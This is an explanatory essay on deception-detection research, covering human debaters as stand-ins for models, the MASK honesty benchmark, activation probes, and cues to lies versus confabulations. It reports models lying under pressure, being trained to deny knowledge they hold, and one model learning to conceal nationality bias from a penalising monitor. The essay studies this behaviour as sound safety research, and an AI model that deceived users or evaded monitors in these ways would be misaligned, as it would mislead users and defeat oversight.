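# Deliberate human lies and confabulated model errors in deception-detection studies

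## Why human liars stand in for models, and what the substitution changes

Deception-detection studies measure how well a judge, either a person or a computer program, can tell false statements from true ones. This matters for AI safety because people now take answers from language models on matters they cannot check themselves, and researchers want supervision methods that would reveal wrong answers. In many of these experiments, however, the speaker is a person rather than a model. The experimenter asks that person to argue for the false side of a question and treats the result as a preview of how an unreliable AI system would behave.

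*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used competitive debaters from New York University to stand in for models. A debater assigned the wrong answer to a question about a science-fiction story reads the story, sees that the answer is wrong, and defends it before a judge who has never read the story. She quotes the passages that help her and leaves out the paragraph that would refute her. In contrast, a lawyer in 2023 prepared a court brief with ChatGPT and then discovered that most of the cases it cited did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel complained of "bogus judicial decisions, with bogus quotes and bogus internal citations". ChatGPT had generated a plausible citation wherever one belonged, and this can be explained without assuming that it had the real cases ready and hid them.

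The debater's judge and the lawyer both faced fluent, confident, false text. Whether someone who has learned to catch the debater's lies would also catch the chatbot's errors depends on transfer, the degree to which skill at detecting one kind of falsehood carries over to another.

### Lies, mistakes and confabulations

A lie is a false statement by a speaker who believes it is false and wants the listener to believe it. (The traditional definition in philosophy doesn't require the statement to be false, but a judge's score depends on what is actually false.) The debater's false statement meets this definition, but it is an unusual kind of lie, an assigned lie. Somebody gave her the side, the judge knows that such assignments happen, and she risks nothing worse than a low place on a leaderboard. An honest mistake is a false statement by a person who believes it. Debate experiments also produce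 these by accident when the debater with the correct answer misreads part of the story.

Writers disagree about what to call a chatbot's errors. "Hallucination" is the most common term, but Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, object that a hallucination is a perceptual experience without a stimulus, whereas a chatbot produces language without perceiving anything. Other writers prefer "confabulation", a term from psychiatry and the study of memory, because it suggests filling a gap without any intent to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry object to this term too. They point out that psychologists use it in several senses and that, on a common account, human confabulators sincerely believe their stories. In the memory sense, a confabulator also needs a personal past to misremember.

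Another metaphor for chatbot output is "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to lead others away from it, while a bullshitter does not care what is true. Pantsar and Fabry reject this metaphor along with the rest. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, defends it and argues that a chatbot is bullshitting even when it says true things. If the same process does produce both true and false answers, a judge who looks for signs of deceptive intent may find no difference between them. Experiments can test this conjecture about models.

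An experimenter can use "confabulation" without settling the dispute over the term, to mean only a fluent false statement that the speaker does not know is false. This definition implies nothing about the speaker's memory or sincerity.

### Debate and consultancy

Most of the relevant experiments use one of two protocols. In debate, two informed speakers defend opposing answers before a less informed judge. In consultancy, a single informed speaker defends an answer that is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues ran both on QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They chose questions that readers with unlimited time got right but most readers with only 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong. They kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Since the stories are fiction, a judge can rarely guess the answer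 from general knowledge.

A debate begins with the judge, who reads the question and states a probability for each answer. Chance decides which debater defends which. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's, and from then on the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotation from the story. The software highlights these quotations, so the judge can trust that the words are genuine (though not that they are representative). On each turn the judge can ask questions or comment, gives a new probability, and then either stops or pays a small penalty for another round. The judge's score is

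S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice and ends with 80% on the correct answer scores log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. With the same 80% on the wrong answer the score drops to about −2.42, and a judge who says 50/50 at the outset and leaves gets exactly −1. The rule makes it pay to report one's real uncertainty, and it punishes confident error hard. Each debater scores the logarithm of the probability that the judge ends up giving to that debater's own answer. Whoever has drawn the wrong answer therefore has every reason to argue it well.

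In consultancy, the consultant argues without an opponent. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with up to 500 of quotation, so that each round contains as much argument as a round of debate. The judge sees both answers but hears a case for only one, and has to question the consultant to bring out any contrary evidence.

Consultancy depends more than debate on the judge's own ability to detect lies. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The judge doesn't have to notice a lie if the opponent notices it and can show it, but in consultancy there is no opponent to do this. Consultancy is therefore the purer test of lie detection itself, and a judge's record in debate is weaker evidence of whether that judge can tell when a speaker is lying.

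### Why people play the part of the machine

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, made the general case for experiments with people in every role. Debate depends on its human judge, but in 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in natural language. Researchers could either wait for one, learning nothing about judges in the meantime, or work with toy problems. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the machines instead. The idea adapts the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person does the computer's job, except that here nobody hides the substitution. They argued that findings about judges would stay useful even if the training methods went out of date, because people would not change with the algorithms.

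By 2023 models could argue, though not well, and Michael and colleagues included GPT-4 as a debater in part of their study. They used people for the main comparison because they wanted the strongest debaters they could get. A supervision method that works against a clumsy debater may fail against a skilled one, and the systems that most need supervision do not exist yet. Practised human debaters were the nearest available substitute for those systems.

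Irving and Askell's requirements for a good task include the absence of "tells", signs of deception that a human liar gives off and an AI would not, such as tone of voice, eye contact, and the extra time it takes to make up a plausible story. Irving and Askell had met this problem in a game of their own. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, one of them lies about which it is, and the judge may look at a single pixel from each. A judge can ruin the game by giving both players 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because the honest player can list them faster than the liar can invent them. There is no reason to expect this to catch a machine that composes false details as fast as true ones. Michael and colleagues guarded against a similar tell by showing the judge neither speech until both were finished, since their dishonest debaters often took longer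 to write.

People may also lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying. Irving and Askell worried about this more than about weak debating in general, since it puts only the dishonest side at a disadvantage. If the honest side then won, the protocol would look better than it is.

Their article also describes a difference more basic than tells. A capable system may give answers that sound right but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. They write that this is "not the same as intentional deception", since a system that learned from human approval might have no notion of truth apart from what people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that would rate well. If the raters cannot tell true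 from false, training will favour whatever sounds true. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of this situation. It replaces the gradual effect of training with a consultant who tries to mislead half of the time.

A judge who relies on spotting evasion could well find a confabulating model harder to catch than a deliberate human liar. The liar has something to hide, and hiding it can leave traces, such as an evaded question or a quotation that stops one sentence too early. A model that doesn't know its answer is false has no reason to evade. Human liars are the "worst case" in terms of motive, since a speaker trying to fool the judge should be more dangerous than one who is merely wrong, but success against human consultants would not guarantee that a judge does at least as well against models.

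### Two factors and four cells

The debater is a human who knows the statement is false, while the chatbot is a model that produces a falsehood unknowingly. Combining the two factors, human or model and knowing or unknowing, gives four kinds of falsehood.

| Speaker | Knows the statement is false | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Lie, including the assigned lie of a debater or consultant | Honest mistake |
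| Model | Knowing lie, as when a prompt gives the model a reason to mislead | Confabulation |

In the lower row, "knows" is shorthand for having latent knowledge, which is information that researchers can recover from the model even though its answer contradicts that information. Researchers need separate tests to show that a model has such knowledge.

The cell for knowing model lies is not just there to complete the square. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, fill it on purpose, and they complain that most earlier work lumps lying and hallucination together. For simple factual questions they define

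P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

The upper quantity is the probability of a wrong answer to a plain question. The lower one, P(lying), is the probability of a wrong answer when the prompt supplies a motive, either openly (an instruction to lie about the capital of Australia) or by implication (the role of a sales agent who must sell no matter what). A high P(lying) does not establish a lie, because a model that lacks the answer will also get it wrong when told to lie. Huan and colleagues therefore call a wrong answer a lie only when the model has the true answer.

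A study that trains judges on human liars and then tests them on model confabulations moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right, which changes both the type of speaker and whether the falsehood is told knowingly. If the judges do badly, they may have relied on signs of a human author under strain, such as awkward phrasing or slowness, which disappear when a model writes. Or they may have relied on signs of concealment, which disappear when the speaker has nothing to conceal. These explanations call for different remedies, but the results can't show which is right. Testing the judges on the other two cells, honest human mistakes and knowing model lies, can separate the explanations because each differs from human lies in only one factor.

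A judge's success also needs careful interpretation. A cue is any feature of a statement from which a judge infers that it is false. Some cues come from the speaker's state of mind and others from the content, such as a quotation that doesn't support the claim beside it. A judge who checks claims against quotations is not detecting lies, and that habit might carry over to every cell. A provenance cue shows only who or what wrote a text. If all the false statements in a test come from a model and all the true ones from people, a judge can score perfectly by recognising machine prose.

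Some test material is hard to place in the table. A natural error is one that a model makes in ordinary use, without being told to. It is often a confabulation, but it need not be, since the model may have latent knowledge of the right answer. An inserted error is one that a person deliberately adds to an otherwise ordinary answer. The model that wrote most of the text was not lying, but the person who wrote the one false part knew what was wrong with it.

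### Counting a judge's errors

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how a judge errs. Suppose a judge hears 100 statements, 50 of them false. She calls 20 of the false ones false, and 10 of the true ones. Her hit rate, the share of false statements judged false, is 40%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of true statements judged false, is 20%. Her accuracy is 60%. She also judged 70 statements true when only 50 were. If the evidence didn't justify this, she shows truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants.

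The share of all judged statements that are false is the base rate, which in this example is 50%. Let it fall to 10% and leave the judge exactly as she was. She now catches 4 of the 10 false statements and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 true ones, which makes her right 76 times in 100. In general, with base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

accuracy = bH + (1 − b)(1 − F)

Her accuracy has risen by 16 points, although her skill has not changed. Her accusations have become much less reliable, with 4 of 22 correct compared with 20 of 30 before. She also looks too suspicious, since she accepts 78 statements when 90 are true.

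Michael and colleagues have consultants argue for the correct answer half the time, and they note that a model trained in the usual way may well be right more often. A judge used to consultants who are wrong half the time could be just as suspicious of a model that is wrong one time in ten, and so raise false alarms without being any worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Truth bias is less likely to affect verdicts in debate than in consultancy. A debate judge must weigh two answers against each other, exactly one of which is false, so even a very trusting judge cannot accept both, whereas a judge in consultancy can believe whoever is talking.

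## Establishing whether a speaker knew the statement was false

Showing that a speaker knew a statement was false is harder than showing that it was false, which takes only a reliable source. Researchers use quite different evidence of this knowledge for people and for models.

### What a human speaker knew

Debate experiments usually label whoever was assigned the wrong answer as the liar, but the assignment doesn't show what each debater believed. Suppose both debaters misread the same paragraph and think the wrong answer is right. The debater assigned that answer is honestly mistaken but is labeled a liar. Her opponent argues for the correct answer while believing it is false, and he is labeled honest.

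Access to the source rules out some of these errors, since a debater who never opened the story cannot know what happens in it. But a debater who opened it may still have misunderstood it, and one who skimmed it may believe the tempting wrong answer herself.

It is safer to record what debaters believe before the debate than to ask them afterwards whether they knew a statement was false. After reading the story, and before sides are assigned, each debater can privately write down an answer and how confident she is in it. By the end of the debate, she may have talked herself into the case she was building, or heard the result and adjusted her memory to fit. Some people would also rather claim a clever lie than admit they misread the story.

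Even a well-founded label applies to the answer as a whole, not to each sentence, because every quotation in a misleading speech may be genuine. Judges who have to mark individual sentences as lies therefore need finer labels than judges who only choose between two answers.

### Asking a model with and without pressure

Nobody can list what a model took in during training, so researchers infer what it knows from its answers. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, ask each model the same thing twice, once neutrally and once with a reason to lie. They count as a model's belief the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt rewards a falsehood, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. Write B for that belief, S for the model's statement under pressure and T for the truth. Then

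honest: S = B

accurate: B = T

A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally, but Sydney under pressure, is accurate but dishonest. If it names Sydney both times, it is honest but inaccurate. If it names Sydney when asked neutrally and Canberra under pressure, MASK counts the second answer as a lie even though it is true, so a study of false statements must also require that the statement be false (S ≠ T).

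The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which Ren and colleagues keep private. Each contains a proposition with a checkable value, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a human-written pressure prompt in which honesty conflicts with another goal. The model answers the pressure prompt and three neutral questions about the proposition, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A second model extracts the value asserted in each reply, and a program compares the values. Vague replies to the pressure prompt count as evasion. If the neutral replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the example is labeled "no belief".

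Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lie rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The rate for GPT-4o was 44.5%. None of the leading models was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest. Scale Labs runs a MASK leaderboard.

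The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), and evasions and "no belief" cases count as not lying. A model with no consistent beliefs would therefore score 100%. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more chances to be scored as lying, which may explain part of the negative correlation between model size and honesty score. The "no belief" cases need their own label.

The labels are fairly good but far from exact. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic procedure 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier answer had been truthful, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. Neither check establishes intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues built into the scenarios and did not test separately.

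The number of attempts also affects how many lies a study counts, because a model's answers can vary between attempts. Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests, includes an implementation of *MASK* that lets the user repeat the assessment and record a lie if any attempt produces one. If a model lies on 20% of independent attempts, five attempts will produce at least one lie 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Two studies that use different numbers of attempts can therefore label the same model quite differently.

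A faulty answer key can also lead researchers to label honest answers as lies. In a test setting called Harm Pressure, which Anthropic used with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implies that the user would misuse a right one. If the model answers correctly under harmless wordings, researchers label the wrong answer a lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model recheck the answer keys in another version of this dataset, built with Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewing model can also be wrong, but manual spot checks of the underlying question set found a similarly high error rate. Anthropic's labels had far fewer problems, with one key flagged as wrong and 15 questions as possibly ambiguous.

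### Role-play

In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that it is, and adds stage directions about its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. MASK would label the answer a lie. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that it is one, because the reply looks like fiction and an author who writes a lying character is not lying to the reader.

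The researchers looked for further signs that models can tell such scenes are artificial. When they asked Gemini who had probably written the prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher for MASK prompts but rarely for prompts from real applications. This is only suggestive, because asking who wrote a prompt may itself draw attention to how artificial it is.

A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. After a MASK prompt, however, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when invited to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake rather than a lie. Comparing this answer with the one Gemini gives in an empty conversation would have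 led researchers to mislabel it as a lie.

Some researchers hope to settle such cases with a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether a model's output is true from its internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing probes on role-play. They gave three models 15 personas whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The models answered about 100 yes-or-no questions for each persona, both in character and as an ordinary assistant. After human review, the dataset held 8,916 responses.

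Von Klinski and colleagues labelled statements by comparing them with a "default belief", the answer that the ordinary assistant gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sampled five answers per question and dropped questions that the assistant got wrong. They counted any statement that contradicts the default belief as a lie, including a flat-earther's sincere-sounding remark that the earth is flat. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a user sees the same false content whatever produced it. The definition is reasonable for a content filter, but in a study of deliberate deception it would put actors and liars in the same class.

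The probes did reasonably well when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but in that setup the persona prompt alone is enough to identify the label. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

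| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Short scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple true and false statements in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 |
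| The same kind of statements, plus questions where the prompt demands the wrong answer (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 |

A further test suggests why some probes failed. The model was told to answer a simple sum in square brackets, and each probe scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets and an incorrect answer in the right ones. Almost every earlier probe scored the incorrect answer higher. The one exception was a minimal probe that also gave reversed scores elsewhere. The failing probes had apparently learned to detect obedience to instructions, which usually accompanied truth in their training data. The new probe passed this test, but von Klinski and colleagues had designed its training data to separate truth from obedience, and they expect other confusions to remain. An experimenter who used one of the failing probes to decide which role-played answers were lies would partly be measuring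 obedience.

### Agreement with a user's error, and invented reasons

Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, although it names Canberra in a fresh conversation. It may have given in while still treating Canberra as the capital, or it may have accepted the user's claim as information. It may also have a trained habit of agreeing, regardless of what it has learned about capitals. MASK avoids the second possibility by excluding prompts that claim new evidence for a falsehood, but such claims are common in ordinary conversations.

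A follow-up question in the same conversation can help if its answer depends on the disputed fact. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France and so sends a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. If a model that has agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia then gives directions to Canberra, it has kept the correct belief despite agreeing. Directions to Sydney are less informative, since the model may have changed its belief or may just be continuing to agree.

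Smith and colleagues exclude sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, from their definition of strategic deception. Developers can measure sycophancy from behaviour and train against it without deciding what the model intended. Intent is harder to set aside in a transfer study, because agreement with a user could be a knowing or an unknowing falsehood.

It is even harder to establish whether a speaker knew that an explanation was false. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which then made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. These criticisms appear to explain the decisions but hide the role of nationality. The model might have planned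 this concealment each time, or it might have acquired a habit of harsher wording without intending to conceal anything. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

Asking a model for its real reason won't settle whether it knew its explanation was false, because models can be wrong about themselves. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary release of Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and training, it falsely confessed on four of 22 yes-or-no questions, including by claiming to have a hidden objective. In a separate set of questions about traits such as fabricating citations, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time to traits nobody had trained into it, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. A confession from a model like Llama is therefore weak evidence of a lie. A false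 explanation should count as a lie only when other evidence, such as reasoning written before the answer, shows that the real cause was available to the model.

### Answers that contradict latent knowledge

Better evidence comes from models that use a fact in one place and deny it in another. Cooney and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen to treat the user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked for a French translation of a first-person sentence, one model chose feminine forms ("je suis allée"). When the user asked directly about her gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew she was female, then answered that it had no such information. On new tasks that only implied gender, the two versions assumed the gender they had been trained on in 60% and 78% of cases.

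This method has a built-in bias. Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only label lies that leave some trace in the reasoning or in other behaviour. The test set omits all other lies, so a detector's score may be too high.

Huan and colleagues examined the inner workings of Llama 3.1 8B, using questions that it nearly always got right when asked plainly and nearly always got wrong when the prompt told it to lie. They switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, and the rate of wrong answers fell to the ordinary error rate. The model had the right answer available, and a small part of the network was suppressing it. However, the experiment only tested lies that the prompt openly requested, and natural errors may not work in the same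 way.

An experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B produced errors that were closer to natural ones. Researchers showed the model 400 blog posts and asked it to argue for the author's gender and commit to one answer. They did not tell it to lie, and it chose the wrong gender 29% of the time. They then sampled many answers per post and kept 34 that were persuasive and false. A probe on the model's activations just before it began to reason recovered the true gender in 74% of those cases.

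This suggests that the model often had better information than it used, but doesn't show that it lied in 74% of the cases. Guessing would have been right about half the time. If the probe either reads real information or guesses at random, a score of 74% means it read real information in roughly 48% of the cases. With only 34 answers, the 95% interval for the score is also wide, from about 57% to 85%. And the researchers trained the probe on the true genders, so it may have picked up clues in the text that the model encoded but never connected with its answer. For any single post, the label "undetermined" is better supported than "lie".

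The same researchers asked whether training on such answers would make a model dishonest in general. They trained one copy on its correct arguments and another on its incorrect ones. They also took 284 correct arguments and reversed only the final answer. On 90 questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors, true and false training each reduced official framing by about 14 percentage points, which suggests that further training itself caused the reduction. Only training on the persuasive falsehoods that the probe contradicted increased official framing, and it did so slightly. That training did not change the model's MASK results.

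So contradicting latent knowledge was not enough, in this setting, to produce the general deceptiveness we would expect of a person who lies as a matter of policy. That fits the view that most such falsehoods are local faults. But the original answers could still have been lies, because a single lie need not lead to lies on other topics, in models or in people. Models might also still acquire broader dishonesty. The training was short and covered only one kind of latent knowledge, and other experiments have found that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can cause bad behaviour in many other areas.

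### Whether "belief" and "intent" apply to models

All these labels assume that a model can believe something. Ren and colleagues defend this assumption with evidence that models store facts and use them consistently. For instance, a model trained only on moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and larger models pass more of MASK's consistency checks. On this view, we can say a model believes something when a stable answer guides its behaviour across contexts, without claiming that it believes things as a person does.

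Smith and colleagues accept a similar definition. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. (Other philosophers also require an internal structure that represents the proposition.) But Smith and colleagues doubt that this method gives clear results for language models. We can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety, but we are unsure of a model's goals as well as its beliefs. A model's apparent beliefs also shift with the prompt far more than a person's do. Finally, a chatbot only produces statements. If someone says a safe is empty and then goes back for the money, the action shows what they really believed, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, there is no action to show which statement reflects its belief. Smith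 and colleagues expect agents that take actions, such as coding systems, to provide better evidence.

Intent is also hard to establish. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what happens when the owner becomes sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining is probably following a habit. Researchers can similarly vary what a prompt says the listener already knows and check whether the falsehood changes.

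A speaker sometimes knows a statement is false without intending anyone to believe it. In an early version of Harm Pressure, Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then told the user that the answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt his plan. The model knew (in Dennett's sense) that the answer was false, but it can hardly have wanted him to believe it.

A study of judges can leave much of this dispute open. Such a study tests whether falsehoods that contradict knowledge available to the speaker give judges different cues from falsehoods that don't, and an experimenter can describe the two kinds by the tests each statement passed. But the doubts about shifting beliefs remain, because mislabeled statements mix the two groups being compared.

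### A labelling procedure

The following steps combine the checks above. The experimenter should carry them out before any judge sees the material.

1. **Check the answer key.** Have someone who hasn't seen the speakers' answers confirm what is true. Discard ambiguous questions and statements that turn out to be true.

2. **For a person, compare the statement with the private answer.** If she confidently wrote down the truth after reading the source and then argued for the false side she had drawn, label it an assigned lie. If she privately gave the same false answer, label it an honest mistake. If she was unsure or there is no private record, label it undetermined.

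3. **For a model, ask neutrally.** Use several fresh conversations, different wordings and at least one indirect question. If the model never produces the truth and nothing else suggests that it has it, label the falsehood a confabulation. If it is right only some of the time, label the falsehood undetermined unless step 5 supplies better evidence.

4. **Set role-play apart.** If the prompt sets up a character or a story and the user would recognise the answer as part of it, label it role-play and leave it out of the comparison between lies and confabulations.

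5. **Look for the knowledge in the conversation where the falsehood occurred.** Reasoning that states the truth before the answer is good evidence, and so is an action or a later reply that depends on the truth. A probe or a confession can add support but should not decide the label alone.

6. **Look for an attempt to mislead.** Check whether the falsehood served a goal in the prompt or in the model's reasoning, and whether it changes when the listener already knows the truth. Label it a knowing lie if the model passes both this step and step 5. If it passes only step 5, record a known falsehood with undetermined intent.

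7. **Label everything else undetermined, and report how much there is.** Then work out how far these cases could change the result.

Undetermined falsehoods can greatly change the measured gap between lies and confabulations. Suppose a judge catches 35 of 50 lies (70%), 12 of 30 confabulations (40%) and 14 of 20 undetermined falsehoods. Without the undetermined falsehoods, the gap is 30 points. If the 14 she caught were really confabulations and the 6 she missed were lies, her hit rates would be 62.5% for lies and 59% for confabulations, a gap of about 3 points. If the 14 were lies and the 6 were confabulations, the gap would be 43 points.

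## How lies and confabulations differ in wording and in repeated answers

A judge may be unable to tell lies from confabulations even when an experimenter can. The two could differ in the wording of a single statement, or in how much the answer changes when someone asks the same question many times. Psychologists have studied the wording of human lies for decades. Much less research exists on the wording of confabulations, and much of it compares model text with human text, although the useful comparison is between false and true text from the same model.

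### How human liars choose their words

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying. On average, liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers, told less compelling stories and seemed more tense. Their accounts also had fewer unusual details and fewer ordinary imperfections, such as corrections or admitted lapses of memory. Many other behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

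Even the better cues are weak. For amount of detail, the standardised difference is only about 0.3. This is the gap between the average truthful account and the average lie, divided by the standard deviation. If both kinds of account follow normal distributions with equal spread, and d is the standardised difference, then

P(a random truthful account is more detailed than a random lie) = Φ(d/√2)

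where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.3 the probability is 58%. A judge who hears one account at a time, half of them lies, and uses the best possible cut-off would be right about 56% of the time.

*Are Computers Effective Lie Detectors?* (Hauch, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 44 studies that used software to look for a total of 79 linguistic cues. Liars showed more signs of mental effort than truth-tellers, expressed more negative emotion and distanced themselves more from events. They used fewer words about thinking and about what they saw, heard or felt. They did not sound more uncertain. The overall effect was small, and it varied with the type of event, the speaker's motivation and how intensely the speaker and listener interacted.

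*Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* offers an explanation for why words give away more than behaviour. Liars and truth-tellers behave alike because both try to look calm, but they plan their words differently. Truth-tellers tend to tell everything, while liars keep the story simple and leave out whatever might incriminate them. In a meta-analysis cited there, observers who could only hear the speaker were right 63% of the time, compared with 52% for observers who could only see the speaker.

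Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection*, proposed that people judge by detail alone, since it is the best-supported verbal cue. People who followed this rule did better than chance, while people who trusted their intuition did not. *How Researchers Can Make Verbal Lie Detection More Attractive for Practitioners* accepts that total detail appears to be the most diagnostic cue but calls it unsuitable for practice, because researchers measure it by counting units of information in a transcript, which a border official has no time to do.

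Looking for detail can also make people worse at detecting lies. In *Arabic Within Culture Forensic Interviews*, 23% of observers told to look for detail recognised a lying interviewee, compared with 43% of observers not given that instruction. The experiment used a single liar, who may have been good at supplying detail. But a judge who sees one speaker and has no other account for comparison is in the same position as those observers.

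This cue is even less useful in debate experiments, because both debaters get equal space and a dishonest one can fill it with real details quoted from the story.

Counting only the details that somebody could check makes the cue better at separating lies from truth. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details*, reason that liars want to sound detailed, but that any detail an investigator can check, such as a named witness or a card payment, may expose them. A liar will therefore say plenty about what she thought on a solitary walk and little about whom she phoned.

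### Cues that change direction

Some of the averages reverse when the setting changes. In *Decoding Deception in the Online Marketplace*, Salminen, Mustak and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,070 reviews by 307 people in the United Kingdom, half about real experiences and half about fake brands. The fake reviews contained more language about cognitive processes, the opposite of the average in the meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues. The fake reviews also exaggerated emotion.

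Earlier studies that Salminen and colleagues list show similar reversals. Several found more first-person words in fake reviews, although liars generally distance themselves. One found more positive emotion and more perception words in the fake reviews, and more negative emotion in the genuine ones. A likely reason is that a suspect wants to appear far from the scene, whereas someone faking a hotel review has to convince readers that she was there.

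A method that detects one kind of human lie may not work even on another kind of human lie. Salminen and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers trained on fake reviews that crowd workers wrote on assignment generalised poorly to real-world fake reviews. Both sets consisted of human lies, so a shift from human lies to model errors cannot explain the failure.

DePaulo and colleagues found clearer cues to deception when speakers badly wanted to succeed, especially when their self-image was at stake rather than money. An assigned lie may therefore be harder to catch than a lie that protects a reputation, although competitive debaters also care about winning.

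### Hotel reviews without a truthful model

Several studies have compared human lies with model text by having ChatGPT review hotels. They build on an older collection of reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, which contains 400 truthful reviews from TripAdvisor and 400 fake ones that people wrote on request without having stayed at the hotels.

The preprint *Linguistic Markers of AI-Generated Text Versus Human-Generated Text* (Markowitz, Hancock and Bailenson, 2023) compared 1,200 hotel reviews and 900 news headlines by people and by ChatGPT. The AI text was more analytic, emotional and descriptive than the human text, and harder to read. Classifiers told the two apart with 66% to 86% accuracy, which measures how well software can recognise ChatGPT's authorship, not how well it can recognise a falsehood.

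In *I Slept Like a Baby*, Giorgi, Markowitz and colleagues (2023) compared 400 truthful human reviews, 400 deceptive human reviews and 400 reviews by ChatGPT. They used software to estimate 13 traits of each review's apparent author, including age, personality and empathy, then trained a simple classifier on these traits to distinguish each pair of groups.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and truthful people | 0.966 |
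| ChatGPT and lying people | 0.925 |
| Truthful people and lying people | 0.678 |

ChatGPT's reviews were easy to recognise because they resembled one another, with estimated traits that varied much less than those of people's reviews. Truthful and deceptive reviews by people were much alike, and estimated empathy was the only one of the eight named traits that differed significantly between them.

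Neither hotel-review comparison includes truthful reviews by a model. Both research teams treat every ChatGPT review as "inherently deceptive", because a chatbot has never slept in a hotel. This is a defensible view of the sentence "I slept like a baby", but it leaves one of the four necessary groups empty. Write M for the average level of some cue, with subscripts for the speaker and for whether the text is true. The effect of falsity on that cue is

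in people: M(human, false) − M(human, true)

in models: M(model, false) − M(model, true)

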